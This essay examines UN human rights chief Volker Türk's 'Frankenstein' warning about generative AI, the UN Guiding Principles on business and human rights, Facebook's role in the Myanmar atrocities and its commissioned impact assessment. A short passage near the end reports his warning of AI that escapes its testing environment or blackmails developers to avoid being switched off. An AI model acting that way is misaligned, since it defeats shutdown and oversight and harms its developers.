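# Volker Türk's "Frankenstein" warning about AI and his call for human rights impact assessments

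## Volker Türk, his office and the UN standards for companies

In November 2025 Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned that generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) could become a modern Frankenstein's monster, with human rights as its first casualty, as SpaceDaily reported in *UN rights chief warns over generative AI* (2025). He repeated the comparison in February 2026 and this time called on companies to carry out a human rights impact assessment when they "design, roll out and market" AI tools, as Sharma reported in *UN rights chief* (2026). Such an assessment is a study of whose rights a product could harm, which rights those are, and how severe and how likely the harm would be.

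Türk's office gives him a wide mandate to speak but almost no power to compel, so he cannot make any company carry out human rights impact assessments. His demand rests on the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which asked companies for such assessments more than a decade before generative AI came into wide public use.

### The High Commissioner and the Human Rights Council

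Türk is an Austrian lawyer who has spent almost his entire career in the UN system, according to King's *A Divided Vote for the UN’s Human Rights Chief* (2026). He has been High Commissioner since 2022. The UN General Assembly, which includes all member states, created the post in December 1993 through its resolution *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994). Under that resolution, the Secretary-General appoints the High Commissioner, with the Assembly's approval, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. Türk won renewal in July 2026 by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türk's term as UN human rights chief extended despite US warnings*.

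Under the resolution, the High Commissioner promotes and protects all human rights, advises governments, gives them technical help on request, maintains a dialogue with every government, coordinates the UN's human rights work and reports once a year. The list of duties does not mention companies or include any power to issue binding orders, impose fines or keep products off the market. The Assembly also told the High Commissioner to respect the sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction of states, while recognising human rights as a legitimate concern of the whole international community.

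The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) is part of the UN Secretariat and is based in Geneva. Universal Rights Group's *A Rough Guide to the OHCHR* divides its work into setting standards, monitoring, and support on the ground. Its staff visit prisons and conflict zones, observe trials, publish reports and do a good deal of persuasion. Türk has no other means of influencing AI companies. At the launch of the office's annual report in June 2026, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Launch of the UN Human Rights Report 2025* (2026), he reported more than 5,000 monitoring missions and over 1,300 observed trials in the previous year. He credited his staff with helping to stop Kyrgyzstan from bringing back the death penalty. He also claimed that the office had influenced nearly 140 legal and policy reforms, but acknowledged that they did not come about simply because of its work.

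The Human Rights Council is separate from OHCHR and made up of governments. Under the UN General Assembly's *Human Rights Council* (2006), the Assembly elects its 47 member states by secret ballot for three-year terms. The Council debates, reviews the human rights record of every UN member in turn and makes recommendations. Its resolutions do not bind states, though the United Nations describes a resolution as a strong political signal. Better World Campaign's *UN Explained 2025 Human Rights* (2025) contrasts the Council, a political body subject to diplomacy, with OHCHR, a professional, independent office.

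OHCHR and the Council nevertheless depend on each other. OHCHR acts as the Council's secretariat, and the Council assigns it studies, expert meetings and inquiries into atrocities. These tasks do not always come with funding. The Council ordered an inquiry into abuses in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Türk told diplomats in June 2026 that his office had been unable to get it working in 2025.

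### A shrinking budget

OHCHR is funded partly by UN members' dues and partly by voluntary contributions from governments and other donors, and both have fallen short. In 2025 it received $191.5 million of its approved regular budget of $246 million and raised about $260 million of the $500 million it sought from donors, according to The Daily Star's *UN human rights agency in ‘survival mode’*. For 2026 the General Assembly cut the regular budget by a tenth, to $224.3 million, and Türk appealed for another $400 million in voluntary contributions, as UN News reported in *‘Human rights cannot wait’* (2026). By 9 February only a fifth of the approved money had reached the office, according to *UN financial crisis*, a running list of cuts that the International Service for Human Rights, a non-governmental organisation, compiles from public statements. In June Türk said that he did not expect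 to get the $400 million and that voluntary income was on course to be about $50 million lower than in 2025.

The office has laid off roughly 300 of its 2,000 staff and reduced its presence in 17 countries. Its monitoring missions fell from 11,000 in 2024 to 5,000 in 2025, and its Myanmar programme was cut by more than 60 percent, as JURIST reported in *UN human rights office launches $400M funding appeal* (2026). Some of the cuts directly affect work that concerns technology companies. The UN's expert working group on business and human rights has lost at least a third of its sessions, ISHR found. OHCHR has also had to scale back planned additions to its digital technology staff, and it did not expect to deliver a report on human rights on the internet that the Council had requested.

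Unpaid American dues account for around 95 percent of the UN's shortfall, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN financial crisis threatens to halt human rights work* (2026), although 42 countries had failed to pay by the end of 2025. Late payments also hurt the UN, because it had to return any money it had not spent by the end of the calendar year, even if that money arrived too late to spend. The General Assembly amended a longstanding rule on 30 June 2026 to ease the cash crisis, but severe funding problems remained three weeks later, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026).

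### The Guiding Principles

Professor John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, spent six years on the research and consultation behind the UN principles. The Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. There are 31, each with a commentary, and they expressly create no new obligations in international law. In 2012, OHCHR published a handbook, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, which explains many points that the short text leaves open.

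Ruggie built the principles on three pillars. The first is the duty of states to protect people against abuse by others, including companies. This duty already exists in law. A state is not responsible for every abuse that a private firm commits, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress such abuse. The second pillar is the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to those rights and dealing with any harm in which the company has a part. The principles call this a "responsibility" rather than a "duty" because human rights treaties generally place no direct legal obligations on companies. It applies to companies of every size, even in a country whose government neglects its own obligations. The third pillar is access to remedy. States must give victims a way to seek redress,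 through courts or otherwise, and companies should run their own complaint channels and help repair the harm they do.

How much a company has to do about a harm depends on its part in it. The company may cause the harm itself, like a restaurant that discriminates against customers by race. It may contribute to harm done by someone else. The United Nations handbook gives the example of a company that passes data about internet users to a government, which then traces and prosecutes dissidents. Or the company may be linked to the harm only through its product, as when clinics use a company's scanners to identify female foetuses for abortion. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop and help to remedy it. A company that is only linked to the harm need not provide the remedy, but it should use its influence over whoever did the harm. These distinctions will often be hard to draw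 with AI, because the developer that builds a system and the deployer that uses it on or for people are frequently different firms, and each has reason to blame the other.

### Due diligence, step by step

In practice, Ruggie asks companies to carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and reports the harm it may do to people's rights. The process is concerned with risks to people, whereas "due diligence" in business usually means the checks a buyer makes to avoid a bad deal. A company that has looked only at dangers to itself has not done human rights due diligence, however thorough it was. Principle 17 of the United Nations text defines the process, and the next four principles explain its parts.

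Human rights due diligence begins with the impact assessment, under Principle 18. The company studies the human rights situation where it plans to operate, identifies the people its plans may affect, lists the rights at stake and projects how the activity could harm those people's rights. It should start from all internationally recognised rights, since a business can affect almost any of them. It should draw on human rights expertise, from inside or outside the firm, and consult the people concerned directly, allowing for language and other barriers. If it cannot consult them, it can turn to independent experts or human rights defenders instead. OHCHR advises in its handbook against leaving these conversations entirely to consultants, because the company then never comes to understand the people it affects.

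Under Principle 19, a company has to make someone at the right level responsible for each problem it finds, with a budget and the authority to change decisions. If the harm comes from a supplier or customer, the company should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the other party does, and try to gain more if it has too little. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after checking whether leaving would itself hurt people.

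The company then tracks whether its measures work (Principle 20), using indicators and the accounts of those affected, and tells people outside the company what it has done (Principle 21). If its business poses a risk of severe harm, it should report formally and give enough information for others to judge whether its response was adequate. A firm that prefers to publish little can find justification in the standards, because Ruggie lets companies withhold what legitimate commercial confidentiality requires, and he recommends independent verification of their reports for credibility but does not expect it.

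### Severity, probability and timing

Few companies can deal with every problem at once, so under Principle 24 they should start with the most severe. Severity has three tests, which Ruggie called scale, scope and irremediable character. Scale is the gravity of the harm, and scope is the number of people it affects. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nothing, including compensation, can restore the victims to a position at least equivalent to the one they had before. According to the United Nations handbook, a harm need not meet all three tests to be severe, so a grave wrong to one person can qualify, as can a lesser wrong to millions.

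In OHCHR's approach to human rights, the low probability of a severe harm does not offset its severity. Standard risk assessment, by contrast, gives the likelihood of an event about as much weight as its consequences. A company also may not simply compare the cost of preventing a harm with what it would pay if someone later held it to account. Probability still helps a company decide which potential harms to address first, but only in some circumstances.

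This is attractive for AI, where some of the worst outcomes under discussion are also the least certain, but it is less useful for dividing up a budget. A company facing both a remote catastrophe and a frequent, moderate wrong can learn from the handbook that it must not dismiss the catastrophe, but not how many people to move from the everyday problem to work on it.

The standard is much more definite about timing. In the commentary to Principle 18 of the United Nations text, Ruggie asks companies to assess their human rights impacts before a new activity or business relationship, and again before any major decision or change, such as entering a new market, changing a policy or launching a product. Companies should also reassess when their surroundings change, for example when social tensions rise, and periodically for as long as the activity or relationship lasts.

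Türk's formula follows this closely. Roll-out corresponds to the product launch on Ruggie's list. Design is covered by the commentary to Principle 17, which advises starting as early as possible in the development of a new activity. Marketing brings new customers, and customers count as business relationships. The formula does not mention the time after the sale. This omission matters for AI because people keep finding uses for a general-purpose product that its makers did not plan. OHCHR's handbook gives the start of unintended uses of an established product as a reason to reassess the risks.

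### What a non-binding standard can do

Legal liability remains largely a matter for national law, and no UN body can punish a company for ignoring the Guiding Principles. But a company that follows them by assessing a danger and acting on it can show a judge that it took reasonable steps. Ruggie expected this to help against legal claims, though he warned companies not to assume that due diligence would absolve them. A company that never looked for the danger has a weaker defence, because a claimant may argue that it should have known and would have found out by checking. Ruggie told companies to treat the risk of involvement in the gravest abuses as a question of legal compliance, since most countries prohibit complicity in crimes and a number of them can prosecute companies for it. The UN Development Programme's *When AI governs, who guards our rights?* cites recent verdicts that found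 Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design as a further argument for assessing effects on rights.

A company should be able to show investors, among others, how it conducts itself. Under the United Nations text, states should make clear in their financial reporting rules that harm to human rights can be "material", or important to the company's economic performance. Governments can also influence companies through public money. An export credit agency can demand due diligence from the firms it supports, and a ministry can write human rights terms into its purchasing contracts. The standard gives investors and public buyers a common set of questions, but they have to choose to ask them.

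Lawmakers can turn the same questions into obligations. Ruggie never meant the system to rely on goodwill alone, and the commentary to Principle 3 recommends a mix of voluntary and mandatory measures. A legislature that wants a mandatory measure can adopt definitions that companies have had since 2011. According to UNDP, the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI already explicitly require assessing effects on rights in advance.

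## Myanmar and the first UN warnings about AI, 2018 to 2024

Türk's example of a technology wreaking havoc is Myanmar, where the army and Buddhist nationalists used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, before and during the mass killings of 2017. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, later commissioned the kind of study that Türk wants from AI companies and published it in November 2018, fourteen months after the killings began.

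### Facebook arrives in Myanmar

Military governments censored everything published in Myanmar until 2011, when mobile phone penetration was about 2 percent. By 2017 it was 93 percent, and internet penetration had risen from 0.23 percent to 26 percent, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). Most phones came with Facebook installed, and shop owners commonly set up the buyer's account. In January 2018 Facebook had about 20 million users in the country, as many as there were internet users, according to *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), a study Facebook commissioned from the non-profit consultancy BSR.

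The persecution of the Rohingya began long before this. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) describes how successive governments had made most of them stateless and restricted their travel, marriages and number of children. In 2012, two waves of violence in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar, killed 192 people by the government's count and drove more than 140,000 from their homes. The mission traced the violence to an organised campaign by a Rakhine nationalist party, monks and officials, who used publications, speeches, rallies and a boycott of Muslim shops.

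Facebook received many warnings after that. In July 2014 a viral post falsely blamed two Muslim men for the rape of a Buddhist girl. Deadly riots followed in Mandalay, and the authorities temporarily blocked the site. Amnesty International found that local activists repeatedly contacted the company between 2012 and 2017 and travelled to its headquarters in California, where they told staff that Facebook risked contributing to genocide. In mid-2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the whole country, based in Dublin.

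### The attacks of August 2017

On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts and killed 12 members of the security forces. The army responded within hours and then attacked the Rohingya in hundreds of villages. Soldiers typically arrived in the early morning, fired into houses and set them on fire. In two villages they gathered the inhabitants, then separated out and killed the men and boys. Soldiers raped women and girls on a massive scale, often in front of their families.

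By mid-August 2018, nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. The mission considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. It counted at least 392 villages partly or wholly destroyed, 40 percent of all settlements in northern Rakhine.

Myanmar never let the mission in, so its members and staff relied on 875 interviews with victims and witnesses, satellite images, and documents they had authenticated. They applied a standard of "reasonable grounds", which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. On that basis, they called for the investigation and prosecution of the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and other senior generals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes.

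The mission was more cautious about Facebook. Its report to the UN Human Rights Council described the role of social media as significant and Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". It judged the company's response slow and ineffective, despite recent improvement. The mission did not establish how far posts had led to actual violence and wanted an independent and thorough inquiry into the question. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech for Myanmar alone. UN investigators had used stronger language in March 2018, when they described Facebook's role as "determining", according to TIME's *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a ‘Determining’ Role in Violence*. One UN official feared that Facebook had "turned into a beast", more than seven years before Türk's Frankenstein warning.

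Later evidence showed that the army had secretly run part of the campaign. In *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that prepares files for criminal prosecution, examined 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017. Most had no visible link to the army, and some carried celebrity news, but they often shared administrators and internet addresses and formed a single network with clear ties to the military. The investigators found 10,485 items of hate speech on them, according to The Daily Star's *Facebook Pages*. Dawn (2024) reported that identical material often went up on several pages within minutes, while villages were burning. Facebook removed all 43 pages in August 2018, 37 of them because the people behind them had hidden who they were.

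### What the ranking algorithm did

According to Fortune (2022), Meta long described Facebook as a neutral platform that malicious people had misused, and said it had tried and failed to remove hateful material. Amnesty International rejected that account, pointing to the algorithm that selects and orders what each user sees. It argued that Meta earns more from advertising the longer people stay, so the company built the algorithm to favour posts that draw reactions, and inflammatory posts draw a lot of them.

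In *Doe v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, an American appeals court illustrated the alleged effect with two posts by the same user: a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and a false story about a Rohingya plot against Buddhists. The false story attracts angry comments, arguments and shares, so the algorithm shows it to more people, who react in turn. The user notices which post got the attention and writes more like it.

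Facebook's attempt to help may have triggered the same mechanism. It released stickers for a local peace campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", so that users could post them on hateful messages. According to one activist who promoted the campaign, the algorithm counted the stickers as signs that people were enjoying a post and made the hateful messages more visible.

Amnesty also drew on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. In 2016 company researchers had written of extremism that "[o]ur recommendation systems grow the problem". According to a paper from August 2019, virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on Facebook. These documents are strong evidence that Meta knew about the mechanism. But they concern the platform in general, and several date from after the killings,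 so they cannot show how far the algorithm spread anti-Rohingya posts in Myanmar in 2017.

It is harder still to establish how much of the violence Facebook caused. In a longer version of its findings, quoted by Amnesty International, the mission considered the link between hate speech and real-world acts "more than circumstantial". Amnesty also cites a study of the Rwandan genocide in which killings were 65 to 77 percent higher in villages that could receive a hate radio station than in villages that could not. Amnesty offers no such comparison for Facebook. It relies on testimony, the documents and research into other atrocities.

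Some facts count against treating Facebook as the main cause. Very few people in Myanmar were online during the violence of 2012. In 2017 the army began moving troops into northern Rakhine in early August, weeks before the attacks on its posts. The mission concluded that the generals had planned the operation, and they did not need Facebook to carry it out.

Facebook's effect on the public was probably greater. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher, found it hard to link the events of 2017 to individual posts, but believed that years of campaigning on the site had helped win overwhelming public support for the army's use of force. Public opinion also mattered in the attacks themselves, since Rakhine civilians joined the soldiers in some villages, mostly to loot and burn but also to kill. It is reasonable to think that Facebook made the atrocities easier to commit and to justify, but nobody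 has shown that they would not have happened without it.

### The assessment that Facebook commissioned

BSR carried out the assessment from May to September 2018. Facebook paid for it and could comment on it, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR's staff read company documents, interviewed Facebook employees and visited Myanmar twice, once to take part in meetings that Facebook ran. They consulted around 60 people, including activists, officials and start-ups, and kept their names confidential for safety. The study covered all four of the company's main products but concentrated on Facebook and Messenger. It was not an audit or an inquiry into the crimes of 2017, and BSR did not judge how well Facebook's policies worked in practice.

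BSR's method followed the Guiding Principles. It started from the main human rights treaties and ranked the harms by severity. It then considered how likely each harm was over the next five years, how closely Facebook was connected to it and how much the company could do about it. Threats to people's safety ranked among the gravest, because people could be killed or injured and deleting a post could not undo that. BSR also gave priority to privacy, free expression, children's rights and discrimination. It credited Facebook with greatly expanding free speech in a country that had had almost none, and it quoted a local interviewee who criticized the platform but "desperately" wanted it to succeed.

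BSR concluded that Facebook had neither caused nor contributed to the hate speech and incitement, and was only "linked" to them through users who broke its rules. Under that classification, Facebook had no responsibility to provide a remedy. BSR reached it by treating the danger as posts that Facebook might fail to find and remove. Amnesty focused on posts that Facebook's own algorithm promoted, and concluded that Meta had contributed to the harm and owed the Rohingya a remedy. If the algorithm did favour hateful posts, Amnesty's reading fits the principles better, because the company's own design then contributed to the harm.

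Facebook sounded more contrite than its consultants. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, the announcement that accompanied the consultants' study, Warofka (2018) conceded that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. News outlets took this as a confession, but the findings themselves gave a different picture, according to *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris. The critique's headline called the assessment "anodyne".

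The main weakness of BSR's assessment is its timing. On Ruggie's timetable, Facebook should have commissioned an assessment when Myanmar's telecoms market opened, after the Mandalay riots of 2014 and before it launched a Myanmar version of the site in 2015. By 2018, BSR could rate the likelihood of hate speech as high because it had already occurred and was continuing.

The danger was foreseeable as early as 2014, when Matt Schissler, an academic in Myanmar, warned in a paper that social media and the algorithms that filter it could strengthen the justifications for mass violence. But Facebook ignored or responded weakly to the warnings it did receive, so another document would probably have changed little unless someone inside the company had the authority and budget to act on it.

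### What Facebook changed, and what the victims received

By November 2018 Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages and formed a team of engineers and policy staff for the country. It had begun to remove misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence, and to limit the spread of some violent posts while reviewers examined them. It had also banned 20 people and organisations, including Min Aung Hlaing. Much of this was under way before BSR finished its assessment, so it cannot be credited to the assessment. Facebook did not adopt a stand-alone human rights policy, BSR's first recommendation, until March 2021.

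Warofka reported that in the third quarter of 2018 Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar. It had found 63 percent of them before any user complained, up from 13 percent at the end of 2017. That is a real improvement in detection, but the percentage leaves out any hate speech Facebook missed.

For a small study, *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), the campaign group Human Rights Myanmar tracked 232 Facebook posts that it classed as hate speech. Half disappeared during the tracking. Most of the rest stayed online even after the group reported them and appealed.

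Meta has given the Rohingya nothing that Amnesty International would count as a remedy. Refugees in Bangladesh asked the company to pay for a $1 million education project in their camps. Meta refused in February 2021, saying that it "doesn't directly engage in philanthropic activities". When Amnesty asked what Meta had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms from spreading hatred, the company cited pending lawsuits and did not answer.

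One of those lawsuits sought at least $150 billion. The federal appeals court for the western United States rejected it on 28 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence* (2026). The court relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that bars treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write. The judges held that recommending posts by algorithm is part of publishing, so the law's immunity covers it. They did not decide whether Facebook had caused the violence, because at this stage of a case a court assumes that plausible allegations are true.

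Judge Marsha Berzon objected in a separate opinion that the court's precedents stretch immunity to conduct far removed from traditional publishing (Forster, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*). Curley reported in June that the plaintiffs had asked the full court to rehear the case and that Meta opposed the request (2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

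### The B-Tech project

The fact-finding mission recommended that every social media platform in Myanmar base its moderation on human rights law and engage with OHCHR, according to the extract in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*. In 2019 OHCHR started the B-Tech project to work out what the Guiding Principles require of technology companies.

In its first papers, from 2020, B-Tech asks companies to look for harm in how they make money and design their products, as well as in what customers do with them. B-Tech also addresses the point on which BSR and Amnesty International disagree, taking the view that a company can contribute to a user's wrongdoing if its product encourages it or makes it easier. By that test, Facebook would have had to assess how it ranked posts. Amnesty applied much the same test to Meta in 2022, when it insisted that due diligence cover "technology design decisions".

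The project also brings large technology companies together to compare their methods. It has given them and their critics a shared interpretation of the principles, which helps when they disagree. However, companies are not required to take part or to follow the guidance.

### Bachelet's call for a moratorium

Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, was High Commissioner before Türk. In September 2021 she presented a report on privacy and AI, *The right to privacy in the digital age*, to the Human Rights Council. The report defines AI broadly, in Amnesty International's paraphrase, as technologies that let computers "complement or replace" people in tasks such as making decisions. That definition would include Facebook's ranking algorithm, and the report covered systems that select what people see online, as well as AI used in policing, border control, public services and employment.

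Bachelet called on governments to ban any application of AI that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. She also wanted a moratorium on the sale and use of other high-risk systems until adequate safeguards were in place. Authorities, she said, should suspend facial recognition in public spaces at least until they could show that the technology met privacy standards and had no serious problems of accuracy or discrimination. Under such a moratorium, the seller or the police must show that a system is safe before it is used, instead of victims having to prove harm afterwards.

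She asked companies, and governments that use AI, to carry out human rights due diligence throughout a system's life, from design to sale and operation, with regular and comprehensive impact assessments as a key part. Türk's demand of February 2026 therefore largely repeats his predecessor's.

No worldwide moratorium followed, but the proposed ban had more success, at least on paper. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote its first resolution on AI, which calls on states to stop using systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law. The resolution is not binding and names no such systems. The European Union's AI Act of the same year prohibits specific practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. It still allows police to use live facial recognition, under conditions,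 to search for missing people and for suspects in listed serious crimes, which falls short of what Bachelet wanted.

### The taxonomy of 2024

ChatGPT appeared about a year after Bachelet's report, and B-Tech turned to generative AI. Its taxonomy of 2024 sorts the dangers of the technology under ten headings taken from human rights law:

- freedom from physical and psychological harm
- equality and protection against discrimination
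- privacy
- property
- freedom of thought and opinion
- freedom of expression and access to information
- participation in public affairs
- work
- the rights of the child
- culture, art and science

Each heading has examples. The first includes fake sexual images of real people, and training a model on artists' work without their consent raises questions of property.

Developers and deployers using the taxonomy start from people's rights, whereas many companies start from technical faults such as bias or false output. This helps with the first step of an assessment, because a team that works through all ten headings is less likely to examine only the problems it already knows. But the team cannot determine the severity of a harm in advance from a general list, because severity depends on the product, the country and the people exposed, as Myanmar showed. None of the ten headings deals specifically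 with the loss of human control over AI, which Türk addressed in 2026.

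## The two Frankenstein warnings, November 2025 and February 2026

Türk first compared AI with Frankenstein's monster on 24 November 2025, when he opened the UN Forum on Business and Human Rights in Geneva. He repeated the comparison at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, in an interview that the UN's news service published on 19 February 2026. In November he blamed a lack of rules and the power of a few companies for creating the monster, but in February he blamed developers who know too little about basic principles and end up with something they no longer control.

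### The speech in Geneva

The forum meets every year to discuss how companies and governments apply the Guiding Principles. The 2025 session had more than 4,600 participants from 146 countries, in person and online, a record according to ISHR's *HRC62*.

AI was only one of Türk's subjects, and he treated it as the latest case of business moving faster than the law. UN News reported in *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge* that he also spoke about the exploitation of migrant workers, the profits of fossil fuel companies and attacks on people who document corporate abuses. He criticised governments that were rolling back laws on corporate conduct, and cited recent court decisions in five countries, including Brazil and Thailand, that companies can be liable for abuses linked to their business. He also supported the negotiations on a binding treaty on business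 and human rights. UN News did not mention Frankenstein in its report.

Agence France-Presse, by contrast, put Frankenstein's monster in the first sentence of its report, which SpaceDaily carried. Türk himself said only that AI systems could turn into the monster "without proper safeguards and regulations". He considered privacy, political participation, free expression and work already under threat, and he feared that these threats could grow into harms with "unpredictable consequences". He wanted governments to act together to prevent this.

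Türk also said that corporate power had grown because wealth had accumulated among "a handful of players", some of them richer than entire countries, and that power can lead to abuse when the law does not constrain it. CoinGeek, a digital currency news site, quoted this passage at length, along with his appeal to technology companies to "choose a different path" and build products that serve the public good.

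An advantage of this version of the argument is that it doesn't depend on any theory about how AI works. It would apply to any powerful product that a rich company sells before lawmakers have adequately regulated it. But it is vague, since "proper safeguards" could mean anything from a warning label to a ban.

### The interview in New Delhi

Türk was more specific three months later in Sharma's interview, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards* (2026). When asked about urgent guardrails, he called for human rights impact assessments, just after comparing AI with medicines. In his next answer, which was about bias, he said he had talked to people who design and develop AI and been struck by their "very superficial knowledge about fundamental principles". This reminded him "a little bit" of Frankenstein's monster, because "you develop something that you don't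 control anymore".

Türk talked about developers' ignorance and about assessments in adjacent answers, in an interview that UN News had shortened, but he did not argue that assessments would remedy that ignorance. Still, the two ideas are easy to connect, because a team that has to work out whose rights its product could harm must first learn what those rights are.

The summary above Sharma's interview slightly changes Türk's demand. He wanted assessments when companies "design, roll out and market" their tools, but the summary has "design, development and deployment". That phrase is more common in UN documents, but it leaves out marketing, which strongly influences how customers use a product. A chatbot advertised as a companion for lonely teenagers needs a different assessment from the same chatbot sold to accountants.

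Türk also changed whom he called on to act, from mainly governments in November to companies in February. He said "we need to demand" the assessments but did not explain who "we" were or what would happen to a company that refused. He soon partly addressed these questions. On 27 February he told the Human Rights Council that states have a responsibility to regulate the safety of AI, according to UNOG's *HRC61* (2026). That spring he urged national human rights institutions, the official watchdogs in many countries, to press for mandatory due diligence, as Digital Watch reported in *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference*.

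### Do his examples show a loss of control?

A company can lose control of a product by failing to foresee what customers will do with it, or by being unable to explain why it behaves as it does. In the most serious case, the product resists attempts to correct it or switch it off. Almost all the examples Türk gave in the interview were harms that people do with technology or that companies design into it, although the word "monster" suggests the most serious case.

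Türk's example of havoc was the hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Facebook could have changed its algorithm at any time, so it had control but used it poorly. This can be called a loss of control only in the sense that the algorithm ranked posts nobody at the company had picked.

The Frankenstein comparison fits addiction even worse, because Victor Frankenstein could not get his creature to do what he wanted, while a product that keeps teenagers scrolling until two in the morning may be working as intended. Türk did not want AI companies to "create addictions that poison our minds and souls", and the verdicts against Meta and YouTube that UNDP cites concerned addictive design. It makes sense to blame a company for such a design only if it could have chosen another one.

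Disinformation and misogyny come mostly from people. Several women politicians had told Türk that they were thinking of leaving politics because of what they went through on social media. AI makes such abuse easier, for instance by producing fake sexual images, but it does so by following the abuser's instructions.

Evidence from Britain shows much the same pattern. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the UK Parliament, describes AI that people decided to use on others: to make sexualised deepfakes, scan faces in public without consent, flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities.

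Bias is different because it is often unintended. Türk said a system will have unconscious bias built in if its data come from one part of the world or if only men develop it. The developers' knowledge matters here, since a team that has never thought about discrimination may not test for it. Still, a hidden defect in a system is different from the system escaping anyone's control.

Türk's example of war came closest to the Frankenstein image. He mentioned automated lethal weapons and feared "wars that are no longer controlled by humans". A commander still has to deploy such weapons but may be unable to stop them afterwards.

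OHCHR described a less dramatic way of losing control in a June 2026 report. According to the summary in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, automated decisions are becoming normal in public administration, policing and the armed forces, in ways that amplify bias and make errors progressively harder to detect and correct. Multiple AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) can also jointly cause harms that build up over time. Even if no AI system rebels, a welfare office may find after some years that nobody on its staff can tell which of its decisions were wrong. This scenario would have supported Türk's comparison much better than Myanmar did.

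The evidence Türk offered in February did not fully support the Frankenstein image. He first gave examples that match the popular idea of the monster in September 2026, as part of his later warning of existential risk. Global Issues' *AI* (2026) reports that he spoke of AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers so that they do not switch it off.

This barely weakens his call for assessments and may strengthen it. An assessment has a good chance of identifying in advance the harms done through people, because a company can study its customers, the country it is entering and the groups its users might attack. Developers need technical experiments as well as assessments to learn whether a system would resist being switched off.

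It also leaves open who should do the work, since developers rarely commit these abuses themselves. Howitt (2025), in *Now Every Business will have to Examine the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a consensus at the Geneva forum that attention had been on AI companies for long enough and that responsibility was now shifting to every company that uses the technology. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, by contrast, found that the large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to spot risks.

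The committee has the better argument, and some support for it comes from the forum itself. Participants there heard that AI often enters an organisation through a routine software update, without the buyer considering it or even knowing about it. A hospital cannot assess a system it does not know it has. Türk was right to start with the people who build the product, though deployers also need to look at their own use.

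### What developers know about human rights

Türk based his claim of "superficial knowledge" on his own conversations. He did not say how many there had been, with which companies, or what the developers had got wrong. "Fundamental principles" could refer to human rights law or to ethics in general, and many engineers who have thought hard about fairness have probably never read a human rights treaty.

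Research on the question partly supports him. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. Only 15 percent of the papers connected the project to a societal need, and 1 percent discussed its potential for harm. These figures cover only what researchers wrote in technical papers before ChatGPT appeared, and the researchers may have known more than they wrote.

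David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 for *It's about power* (2023). The engineers reported a wide range of ethical concerns, including military uses, surveillance and privacy. Company incentives or fear of losing their jobs often stopped them from acting. People who worry about ethics are more likely to answer such a survey, so the study cannot show how common these concerns are, but it does show that an engineer can understand a problem and lack the power to fix it.

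Facebook's history in Myanmar fits this second explanation. The company had received so many warnings that it could hardly claim ignorance, and training in human rights law would not have fixed its shortage of moderators.

Luda Svystunova, head of social research at the investment firm Amundi, made a more careful version of Türk's point at the Geneva forum. She argued that because AI is a "black box", companies can identify its risks only if human rights experts engage more directly with the people who develop it. On this view, human rights experts also lack knowledge, since a lawyer who knows the treaties may not know how a model produces its answers or what a developer could change.

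The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If developers do not know enough, companies can hire human rights experts, train their staff and carry out assessments. If they know about the harm and continue because it is profitable, an assessment will change little unless someone outside the company can enforce it. The evidence suggests that both problems exist, and that ignorance explains bias better than it explains addictive products. Türk's November argument, about power and missing law, is therefore the more convincing of the two for several of the harms he listed in February.

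### The argument about corporate power

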